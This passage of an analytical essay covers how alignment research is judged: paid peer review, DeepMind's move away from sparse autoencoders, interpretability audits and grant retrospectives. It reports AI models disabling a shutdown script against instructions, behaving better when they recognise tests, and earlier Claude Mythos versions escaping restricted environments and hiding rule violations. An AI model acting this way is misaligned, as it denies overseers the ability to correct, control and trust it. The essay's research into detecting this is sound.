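|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
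| Quality bonus | none | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

This schedule rewards care more than speed, which is right for theory. Its main flaw is that the page count leaves out appendices, where authors often put their proofs. A reviewer who spends a week on a 40-page appendix would earn no more for it unless the editor called the review excellent. The founders say they may adjust the page count for cases like this.

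They think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate that a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. NeuroDojo (2025), a science blog, discusses a less encouraging experiment in which Cotton and colleagues offered some reviewers $250. The completion rate rose by about 8 percentage points and reviews arrived about a day earlier. Review quality did not noticeably change, although editors failed to rate about a third of the reviews. The Alignment Journal would pay considerably more and tie some of the money to quality, so it might get better results.

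### Friends, rivals and shared assumptions

Payment also creates problems. An editor decides which reviews are excellent and may favor friends. Reviewers may suspect that they will earn more for a positive verdict. The founders acknowledge both risks, and worry that outsiders will see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the reviewers the founders most need, including most UK AISI staff, cannot accept payment but could direct the money to a charity.

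The larger difficulty is that few people understand the work. The Alignment Journal's senior editors include Daniel Murfet, head of research at Timaeus, who works on singular learning theory, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate who leads a separate theoretical agenda. Hardly anyone is better qualified to handle papers on these subjects, but many of the authors will be their collaborators or competitors. The advisory board includes Paul Christiano, who helped review MIRI, and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution. The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps pay for the journal, so if the fund later treats publication there as evidence that a grant succeeded, it will be relying partly on an institution it helped create.

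The founders' rules include some sensible protections. Authors can appeal to the full board of senior editors, and an adviser can hear complaints against the editors. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper, and editors will normally invite at most one reviewer the authors suggest. Reviewers stay anonymous while they work, so a junior researcher can criticise a famous one. The journal normally publishes their names if it accepts the paper but keeps them secret if it rejects it, so a rival can still get a good paper rejected without being named.

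None of this protects against honest reviewers who share a mistaken assumption. The value criterion is particularly weak against this, because a small school of researchers can always judge its own papers the most valuable to read. *Inductive Coherence* would probably have met the criterion in 2016, because MIRI was eager to build on the paper, even though one of Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers saw no reason to care about its theorems. Editors could reduce the problem by always including a reviewer from a neighbouring field, and several of the editors come from such fields themselves. A good reviewer abstract would also say who is likely to benefit from the paper, and funders should notice if it is always the same few people.

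### When AI writes the proofs

AI is making theorems much easier to produce and check. Authors can increasingly submit a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and have an AI system do most of the translation. Reviewers then don't need to follow the argument line by line, but they still have to read the definitions, because the computer confirms only that the conclusion follows from them. If a definition of "corrigible" also fits an agent that disconnects its off switch and then lets people press it, a correct proof about corrigible agents could be useless. Herrmann's caveats about Demski's paper concerned its assumptions and scope, so a proof checker would not have settled any of them.

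AI can also review papers that have no formal proof. The Alignment Journal describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 submissions received one AI review. The reviews gave no score or recommendation and cost less than $1 each. Authors, reviewers and committee members who answered a survey rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint in respondents' written comments was the AI's poor judgement about novelty, significance and impact.

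The trial used 2025 technology, and newer models may judge importance better. In a small comparison by the Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research in economics and policy, the best models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as people agreed with each other. That may not be a demanding standard, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed. In alignment theory, a computer can check a model's proofs, but nobody has a long list of alignment papers that did or did not turn out to reduce risk against which to check the judgements of significance made by models or human reviewers.

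The journal's plans for AI mostly follow this division. Its staff are building a tool that finds mistakes an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If it proves reliable, it could return a flawed paper to the authors before an editor spends time on it. The journal may also buy a specialist AI report on each paper, for about $30, and show it to reviewers only after they have written their own, so that it doesn't influence them. AI will also suggest reviewers. It might widen the small circle of reviewers by finding, for example, a statistician who studies the same problem under another name. An editor can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds.

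Authors and reviewers may use AI as they like, but academics who adopt the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They can't assume that the claims in such papers reflect the authors' own judgement.

The academics behind the pledge say submissions are surging at many venues because AI helps people produce papers. Such a surge would be especially hard for a small alignment theory journal to handle, because reviewers who can judge whether a definition of agency fits real machines are already hard to find.

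Cheap AI labour may help researchers try out speculative agendas, but it also weakens a signal funders have long used. A difficult theorem used to be good evidence that its authors were capable and had thought about the question for months, but now they may only have had access to a good model. A grantmaker can recover some of that evidence in a half-hour call by asking applicants why they chose their definitions and which real system would violate them.

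## How AI companies decide whether to continue interpretability research

The head of a research team at an AI company can tell researchers to work on something else, which a journal editor cannot do when turning down a paper. Around 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and was now choosing projects for their direct usefulness to AI safety. Google DeepMind called this a "strategic pivot" and urged researchers in companies and universities to make the same change.

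Nanda had already talked about giving up on full reverse-engineering when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. Earlier that year, his team had explained why it was losing confidence in its main tool, the sparse autoencoder. It also published the experiments, so outsiders can judge whether they justified the decision.

### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a network's activity into many features in the hope that each has a meaning. Researchers considered one SAE better than another if it rebuilt the network's activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The team's designs kept improving on this measure.

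A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructed activations perfectly would have been very valuable, but it was never likely. Nobody knew how much error an SAE could make before it became useless for catching a deceptive model, or whether halving the error would help at all. Nanda, Engels and colleagues later wrote that six months of work on improving SAEs had taught them little about the question that led them to start, which was whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

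Researchers also measured how interpretable the features were. They had a language model describe each feature, checked how well the description predicted when the feature switched on, and averaged the scores. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the DeepMind team described a hypothetical SAE for which this average would be misleading. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 95,000 of its 100,000 features each respond to one particular pair of neighbouring words, while the other 5,000 do all the rebuilding in a way nobody can interpret. The average score would be excellent, but most of the features active on any ordinary sentence would be impossible to interpret. The team recommends also calculating an average that weights each feature by how often it is active.

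Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, a task that people outside interpretability care about. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tried them on about 3,900 prompts of different kinds. Some contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

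An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations outperformed the classifiers built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the new prompts. The team had expected SAEs to do well there because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidents of the training data. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

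A classifier with a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The gap was partly due to information that SAEs lose. A linear probe given only an SAE's reconstruction of the activations did almost 0.05 worse on the new prompts than one given the original activations.

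This result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. The SAEs also helped the linear probe. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so an SAE feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating them from the harmful ones. The team cleaned the data after noticing this. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcut. Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have outperformed the probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

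They therefore also considered other evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods could match SAEs, even at spotting faults in a dataset. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Other researchers had got poor results when they used SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Not all of this evidence was independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan were two of the five people who wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*.

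Later results have been mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered only 9% of those known features. But *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

Smith and colleagues decided to put much less work into improving SAEs and to keep them as one tool among several. They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but still expected them to be useful for exploring a model when researchers do not know what they are looking for. The decision was reasonable on the evidence, because a research leader needs only good reason to think that the same people could achieve more elsewhere, not proof that the current agenda will fail.

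The team also noticed during the experiment how accurate linear probes were and how little compute they needed. The same team developed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Long prompts and determined attackers made probes harder to use in practice than in the experiment.

### Goals, proxy tasks and time limits

Nanda and colleagues think they would have reached their conclusion about SAEs much sooner if they had tested usefulness from the start. Before adopting a proxy task, they now ask whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards their long-term goal. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because nobody can say which goal it advances.

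A better task can still mislead, as the team's own examples show.

| Long-term goal | Proxy task | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what an advanced model is secretly aiming at | Find a goal that other researchers have trained into a model | The searchers had data that included the suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could find the answer |
| Test a model that can recognise tests | Suppress the recognition and test it again | The intervention might itself make the model behave badly |
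| Catch a model that lies strategically | Detect lies in a set of examples | The detector might only notice open admissions, such as "I should lie now" |

Once they have a task, the researchers first try the methods that take the least effort. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that it would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script even after the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

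The team read Gemini's written reasoning instead of examining its internal activity, which takes substantial resources for such a large model. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini complied every time. This explanation may not hold for every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

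Researchers exploring freely for a limited time should stop every few days to ask what they have found, ideally with someone outside the project. If the period ends before they find a task that their discovery helps with, they may extend it once. The team prefers that researchers explore recent, widely used models, and wants a stronger argument for studying toy models, whose quirks may not carry over.

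The team usually aims for a good signal within two weeks, which makes sense only if good ideas show promise early. Suppose that one research direction in ten is good, and that half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones seem promising within two weeks. The chance that a direction is good then rises from 10% to 36% if it seems promising and falls to about 6% if it doesn't. By dropping the unpromising ones, the team would lose half of the good directions but could try many more directions overall. If only 15% of good directions seemed promising that early, a promising start would raise the chance to just 14%, and a poor start would leave it almost unchanged. Theoretical work is probably closer to this second case.

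Nanda and colleagues accept that the time limit should be longer where experiments take longer. They disagree about how much room to leave for the open-ended curiosity that Richard Ngo defends, but they argue that most researchers are more likely to spend too long on a dead end than to give up too early. The team's own year of work on sparse autoencoders is a good example, but they have not measured how common the mistake is.

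### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example of useful interpretability comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

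Anthropic's interpretability researchers looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that it recognized when it was being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They also became active when the model read emails that Anthropic had written to elicit blackmail.

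The researchers then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, explains that they used SAE features and also pairs of sentences, one describing a scenario as real and the other as fiction. In the simplest version of this second method, researchers average the model's activations for each kind of sentence and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction v that roughly stands for "this is a test". While the model works, they change its activations a to

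a′ = a − c · v

where c sets the strength of the change. Sonnet 4.5 then mentioned tests less often, and Nanda and colleagues put the rate of misaligned behaviour at roughly 8%. Hua describes the effect more cautiously, as an increase that appeared some of the time.

The audit showed that the 0% could not be trusted, but 8% is not the true rate either. The direction v might contain concepts besides test awareness, including some connected with bad behaviour, so subtracting it might make the model act worse for reasons unrelated to test awareness. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but think it is important to check. They also consider current alignment tests highly contrived. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* concedes that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough, because people also need to see how it acts in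 realistic, high-stakes situations.

Even so, the audit is a good argument for research aimed at understanding models. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, said it could not rule out that the low rates of deception were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's researchers could investigate this by changing the model's internal activity and rerunning the tests. Their finding was also easy to adopt because the people who needed it worked for the same company.

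Nanda used the audit in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods, because it did not require anything close to a full understanding of the model. His team stresses that SAEs did not beat ordinary steering at suppressing test awareness, despite all the work put into them. But SAE features helped reveal what the model was representing, and years of research driven more by curiosity had produced both the features and the steering methods. If Anthropic had funded only projects with a quick payoff, its auditors might have had fewer tools to try.

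Jack Lindsey, who led the work, follows DeepMind's recipe only loosely. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, his team of five picks an interesting question, such as what a model's "assistant" persona consists of, and tries every available tool until the answer is clear. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda and colleagues call his team unusually successful but think most researchers need stricter limits. Their best example therefore supports testing discoveries on real problems more than using those problems to choose what to study.

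### The case for full understanding

Within days, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argued that understanding a network's mechanisms makes problems much easier to diagnose. A programmer can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but each printout reveals little and may mislead. A debugger, which shows each step of the program, can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding a model's mechanisms to help in the same way when its behaviour alone cannot show whether it is scheming.

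He also wants knowledge that outlasts current models, since advanced AI will probably look very different. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working than those who only know that it has worked so far.

Gao thinks ambitious interpretability has good ways to measure progress. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature should be active, replace the feature's real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. They can also test a *circuit*, a small part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour, by disabling everything else. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and try to make them gradually stricter. This can discourage researchers from adopting stricter tests, because a paper that meets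 a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one that met a looser standard.

His main evidence is a comparison of two circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, parts of the network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out other parts of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

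They did this by training new models in which most connections are zero, a method OpenAI announced in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2022 researchers had to explain an existing model. The new models are also extremely expensive to train and run. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* says the company will probably never be able to train its leading models this way. Gao hopes instead to produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, and to use what researchers learn from it to understand larger models.

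There is clearly plenty of room to improve on a test that gives everything zero, but better scores may not show that the research is useful. Reconstruction error also had plenty of room to improve, and it improved for a long time without showing whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were useful. Gao's tests are better because they check whether an explanation is right, but they do not show that fully explaining a small model would help anyone make a large one safe.

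One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold. Unlimited time to answer a single question would not solve this, because a perfect answer must also rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would change it. Good approximate explanations are also hard to get, because when a researcher disables one part of a network to see what it does, other parts often make up for the loss. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for approximations, it was unclear how his goal differed from pragmatic interpretability.

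The commenter is right about perfect understanding, but Gao's argument about diagnosis does not require it. A debugger, similarly, is useful to programmers who have never read the whole program. The commenter also agreed with Gao about a lot, and wanted most of the ambitious agendas to continue because many seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

Another commenter gave a better reason to continue the research. If developers use a partial method, such as a lie detector, to decide which models to keep, they will tend to select models whose lies the detector misses. A deeper explanation of why a model lies might stay reliable for longer and let developers fix the cause. The commenter thought an agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. A team that wants signs of progress within two weeks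 would reject many agendas that meet this standard.

### Did researchers follow the famous names?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thought the failure of DeepMind's earlier approach had been entirely foreseeable. Commenting on the team's announcement, he blamed a "genius worship culture" in the AI safety community. He named Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability and co-founder of Anthropic, who had also advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI. He thought admiration for Olah helped keep mechanistic interpretability dominant for years.

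Hendrycks had deliberately left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems in 2021, so his criticism was not just hindsight. But the Sonnet 4.5 audit suggests that he was too dismissive of the field as a whole, and he offered no evidence that prestige was the main cause. Nanda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that many researchers enjoy taking networks apart. Both explanations could be true, and either should worry a funder who relies on a few admired experts.

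If prestige led researchers to work on SAEs, it could just as easily lead them to stop. DeepMind's team is also prestigious, and its safety researchers have advised more than 70 outside projects in two years. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar say they believe the team's change of direction significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere. Some researchers who followed may have evaluated the experiments themselves, but others may have simply trusted DeepMind's judgment.

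### What the companies have done since

Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, which includes Nanda's group, so the July 2026 summary is good evidence of what the leadership decided. Shah and Farquhar confirm that mainly negative results with SAEs led the team to move most of its effort elsewhere. They call the present the "midgame" and say they now focus more on getting safety work into Google's products. Nanda and colleagues had denied that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and said they had a lot of freedom. Outsiders cannot check this, but several researchers with no stake in Google's products had argued for the same approach.

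Interpretability researchers at DeepMind now do a wider range of work, including investigating suspicious behaviour, as in the shutdown case, and building tools that compare two versions of a model. In a team update, Engels and others reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from one stage of its training. Conmy, who worked on the SAE experiments, has moved to training Gemini itself. But the company has not abandoned SAEs. It released a large new set of them for outside researchers less than three weeks after announcing the pivot (Google DeepMind, 2025).

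The team also studies what will happen if people can no longer read a model's reasoning. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) examined a Google model that starts with a block of random text and revises the whole block many times, instead of writing one word after another. Each round passes long lists of numbers to the next. The researchers measured the longest chain of computation between points that a person can read. If nobody can read the lists, this chain is up to 28.6 times as long as in the ordinary model on which Google based DiffusionGemma.

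Engels and colleagues then cut the lists down to words the model gave a probability above 3%. The model did just as well on tests of ability, and most of the remaining words were guesses at the final text. With those steps counted as readable, the chain was only 1.1 times as long as in the ordinary model. They warn that a future model with a different design or training might be much harder to read. Developers can use the measure when they choose a design, and it exists because theorists first worked out a precise definition of hidden reasoning.

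Interpretability research may soon matter more, because reading what a model writes, the method that takes the team the fewest resources, will catch less if models can do more of their reasoning silently. In a post published in a personal capacity, Nanda reports that OpenAI's Astra can do about 7.2 steps of arithmetic in a row without writing anything down, compared with 4.1 for the next best models. Nanda has also helped create a benchmark of 3,356 questions for tools that translate a model's internal activity into text.

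DeepMind still supports some research with an indirect payoff. Shah and Farquhar's examples are theoretical work on debate between AI systems and the theorem that generally capable agents must contain a model of the world. The pivot was a decision about one team's methods and does not show what the company thinks of theory.

Gao said his essay was his personal opinion and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. OpenAI was publishing both kinds of work at the end of 2025. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, published within a day or so of DeepMind's announcement, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used SAEs on a practical problem, a model that had learned to give false health information and had then begun to misbehave much more widely.

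They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and looked for the features responsible for the bad ones. Switching off each of about two million features in turn would have been too expensive, so they estimated the effect of each with

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a − ā is the difference between the model's activations and their average, and g is how much a small change in the activations would affect the model's error on the bad answer. A feature scores high if it is unusually active and makes the bad answer more likely. The researchers then confirmed the effects of the 100 highest-scoring features by turning those features up or down.

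The top feature responded to provocative, over-the-top political writing. It was also the top feature in a second model, which endorsed its users' beliefs too readily. Turning it up produced a 53% increase in misaligned answers in one experiment and a 40% increase in undesirable endorsements in the other. Hardly anyone would have thought to build a probe for provocative writing to explain both problems, so this is a good example of the kind of discovery for which DeepMind still recommends SAEs. But Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing SAE features and did not test whether a method without SAEs would have found the same thing.

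Anthropic has kept the broadest official goal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes its interpretability team's aim of understanding how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety and positive outcomes". The company has also made interpretability a regular part of the assessments it publishes with new models. For a later system card, Anthropic again suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and also monitored features to investigate cases in which the model had left out important information.

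Anthropic used SAEs in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to that assessment, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Earlier versions of the model had broken out of restricted environments and covered up rule violations. Features for concealment were active when they did, according to *Overview*, from the same guide. This gave Anthropic evidence that the model's actions alone could not provide, since a cover-up can look much like a mistake.

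These findings do not seem to have determined whether Anthropic released the model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* says that the company withheld the model from general use because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. When Anthropic assessed Sonnet 4.5, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer considered all the evidence and decided whether a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold. Interpretability has more influence on how much the company trusts its other tests. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

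## Looking back at grants and agendas

When Nanda's team decided to stop improving sparse autoencoders, it could draw on its own experiments and ask the people who had run them. A funder reviewing a past grant usually has only a few papers, a final report and whatever turns up in an online search. From these, the funder has to work out what the project produced, who used it, and what would have happened without the money.

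Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in a 2016 paper, so it is easy to say what they produced. The idea took about ten years to reach a commercial safeguard. Even now it is hard to say what would have happened without their paper, because linear probes are so simple that somebody else might well have thought of them a year or two later.

Past grants are harder to judge when teams share credit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams each prove a theorem used in a safety method worth 100. If the method needs both theorems, removing either one loses the whole method, so each team has a counterfactual impact of 100, and a funder who added them up would count 200. If either theorem would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each team has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they produced 100.

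The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, gives each team 50 in both cases. It averages what a team adds over every order in which the teams could have arrived. To use it, an evaluator has to estimate what each combination of contributors would have achieved, and ten contributors can form more than a thousand combinations. Research meant to build understanding often has far more than ten contributors, some of whom contributed only a concept that everyone now uses without citation. A grant can also matter mainly because it trained someone who later went on to different work.

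### What became of 23 grants

Nuño Sempere, who researches ways of estimating the value of projects, looked up what had become of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), he searched Google and two forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what the fund had hoped for. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

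| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The success rate depends heavily on the six grants about which Sempere could find very little. The share of grants that did at least as well as expected is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. These six also received more money than any other group. Sempere first assumed that they had probably failed, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to read. Judging grants by a quick search therefore underrates research that produces private notes and half-finished theory.

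Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. He published only two of his assessments, partly because a mistaken bad review could hurt the person it was about. This was considerate, but it prevents outsiders from checking most of his ratings.

The two published examples show that the ratings fall well short of measuring impact. Robert Miles received $39,000 for his videos. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not measure. The other grant paid for a community centre in Moscow. The evidence that the centre would have closed without the money came from the man who ran it.

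Neither example is alignment research, and many of the fund's grants at the time went to projects like these. Sempere noticed that people who had already done similar work tended to do better. A funder who acted on this would choose safer projects but also turn away newcomers.

His categories do not show what difference the fund's own donors made. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) reports that the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 during that round, reopened applications for two weeks, and then gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. To work out what the donation achieved, an evaluator would need to know which grantees the fund would not have supported without it, and whether anyone else would have funded them.

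Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done a review like his. Open Philanthropy reassessed MIRI several times, but mainly to decide on the next grant rather than to find out what the last one had changed.

### Asking researchers what grants were worth

In a later experiment, Sempere asked about counterfactual impact directly (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, 2022). He had six researchers whose judgment he trusted estimate the relative value of the nine AI safety grants over $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018, given everything that had happened since. He asked them to judge each grant rather than the project it funded, since some projects could have found money elsewhere.

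The researchers began with two methods. In one, they compared grants in pairs, estimating, for example, that one was 2 to 10 times as valuable as another. In the other, they arranged the grants in a tree and compared them with one year of Paul Christiano's work. Each estimate was a range that the researcher was 90% sure contained the true value.

Five people used both methods on all nine grants, which gave 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 pairs the ranges did not overlap, which means that the same person had given two confident answers about the same grant that could not both be right. This happened on six of the nine grants for one researcher and on only one for another. The tools probably caused some of these conflicts, since participants found parts of the process painful and the software handled negative values badly. But people whose own estimates conflict this often are unlikely to have a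 precise idea of what a grant achieved.

The group then talked for an hour and gave new estimates, dividing roughly 100 points among the nine grants. For a grant to study the global politics of AI at Oxford, one researcher's range ran from 0.1 to 1,000, another's from 48 to 90 and a third's from −16 to 54. Sempere points out that all six researchers' ranges overlap, and the later estimates for other grants mostly overlapped too. But a range as wide as 0.1 to 1,000 would overlap with almost any other, and the researchers still disagreed about the Oxford grant. One thought it might have done harm, while another was almost certain that it accounted for about half or more of the nine grants' total value.

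The discussion may have brought the estimates together because people shared what they knew, or because they deferred to the most confident participant. Sempere considers agreement a weak but positive sign of accuracy. He suggests having another group estimate the same grants independently, which would be a much better test. One participant later called the results mediocre because the estimates were so inconsistent, but still thought them a good start on a very hard problem.

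Most of the researchers thought that one grant accounted for most of the value and that several were close to worthless. If they are right, a funder's record depends on one or two successes, and an average over all its grants is a poor measure of its judgment.

The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. Sempere reckoned that between half a person and two people working full time could cover every grant made each year by funders associated with effective altruism, the movement behind much of this philanthropy. For important decisions, he recommends working through the steps by which a project might reduce risk. He tried this for the Oxford group with some very quick numbers:

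- a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030
- a 30% chance that it is built in Britain, if so
- a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, if so
- a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well, thanks to the group

Sempere calculated that the risk of catastrophe fell by about 0.08 percentage points, although his figures multiply to about 0.16. When he replaced them with ranges, he got 0.52. The five-point improvement matters most, and he based it mainly on the group's founder having taken a senior job at DeepMind. One critic replied that the estimate left out the group's most important effect, bringing new people into the field. An explicit calculation at least lets critics find such omissions, which they can't do with a bare score.

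Members of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, look back at ideas instead of grants. In an annual review, they nominate posts from an earlier year, write about how well the posts have held up, and vote on them. The delay of a year or more helps separate lasting ideas from fashionable ones, and reviewers can explain how somebody used a post in later work. But a high vote shows what one community values, and a year is a very short time in which to judge a theory. The review can also miss uses of an idea in a company's product, because the people who used it there may not know about the vote.

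### Ngo's history of the field

Richard Ngo, who had defended curiosity-driven research in the dispute over pragmatic interpretability, has since tried to judge the whole field. In a series that began with *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that alignment researchers wanted alignment to progress faster than AI capabilities, but their work mostly had the opposite effect. He says the field gave up on deep scientific understanding and settled for improving existing systems, which helped companies build more powerful ones. He thinks agent foundations is the only part of the field that consistently aims at scientific progress. Ngo now works on agent foundations and admits the conflict of interest, but says he was fairly dismissive of the area during his first five years in AI safety.

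As part of his evidence, Ngo writes that Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI, almost $10 million to university groups and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. He cites a report that OpenAI received only $133 million in donations in total. If so, more than a fifth came from Open Philanthropy. He concludes that Open Philanthropy matched its grants to the recipients' prestige.

The sums are documented, but that explanation is an interpretation. Prestige probably played a part, since the endorsement that led to MIRI's larger grant came from a researcher with an outstanding reputation. But Open Philanthropy had also commissioned detailed reviews of MIRI's papers, and most of the reviewers were unimpressed.

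It is even less clear that more money for MIRI would have made AI safer. Wei Dai, replying to Ngo, said that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so a larger grant in 2016 might have paid for that. When Ngo asked for evidence that this was still the plan in 2016, Dai cited statements from about 2013 and what a former employee had told him, and said he could find no clear retraction. Ngo answered that MIRI's first step was to solve agent foundations, so the plan would have done little damage if it failed. A commenter who was an early contributor to agent foundations called the field extremely fun but saw little connection with the AI that companies are building now.

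Ngo's best-documented example, in the second post, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and other safety researchers helped develop it for language models at OpenAI, as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI. Safety researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic also worked on language models trained this way.

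Whether they changed the course of AI is a separate question. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies that the people who rated answers for OpenAI preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. This is good evidence that RLHF was useful, although it may exaggerate the benefit because OpenAI had trained the small model to please those raters. It doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to do the same.

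Ngo also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. If two groups do harm and either alone would have caused it, he holds both responsible. This is like the case of the two interchangeable theorems, with harm in place of benefit. He is right that counterfactual impact gives a strange answer here, since an evaluator who used nothing else would blame neither group.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise advanced AI, accepted many of Ngo's examples but wanted him to count the benefits too. Marks pointed out that today's models could have been much more destructive. They might have reasoned in a form nobody could read, or been nearly useless for investigating how other models behave. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. He didn't think anyone could reliably evaluate the counterfactuals Marks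 was asking about.

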